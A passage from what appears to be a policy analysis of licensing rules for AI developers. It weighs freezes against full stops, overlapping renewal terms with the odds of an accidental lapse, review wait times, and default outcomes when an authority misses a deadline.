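Replacing a full stop with a freeze would reduce investors' losses most directly. If two thirds of the example cluster served customers and could keep running, a lapse would idle $9 million of equipment a day instead of $27 million. But the authority would lose the power to withdraw a dangerous model already in use, and inspectors would find it harder to spot violations. Developers might like a freeze less than their investors do, because the school-budget model suggests that commissioners refuse renewal more readily when refusal doesn't cut off hospitals and banks.

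Overlapping terms would give developers more warning. Suppose each license lasts 60 days and the commission votes every 30 days on whether to extend it by 30 more. If one vote fails, the developer still has 30 days left, and the commission can vote again before the work stops. A license would lapse by accident only if two votes in a row failed. If each vote has an independent 1% chance of failing by accident, the chance of an accidental lapse in five years drops from 45% without the overlap to less than 1% with it. Real failures often last longer than a month, though, and the 43-day government shutdown of 2025 could have blocked two votes in a row.

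The overlap adds 30 days before any intended stop. With a seven-day evidence cut-off, the average wait rises from 22 days to 52, which is still shorter than the slow commission's 90 days. Overlap works badly with annual reviews. A two-year license that the authority extends every year would give investors at least twelve months' notice, but it would raise the average wait from 8 months to 20.

Decision deadlines would protect developers from an authority that doesn't answer. But if a renewal counts as approved when the authority misses its deadline, the license becomes a notice-and-wait rule, under which developers may proceed unless the authority objects in time. Sending the case to a judge while the work stays halted would preserve the default-off rule, but the authority would still have less time to examine difficult evidence. Officials who expect to run out of time may also refuse doubtful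 applications early, including some that another two weeks of testing would have shown to be safe.
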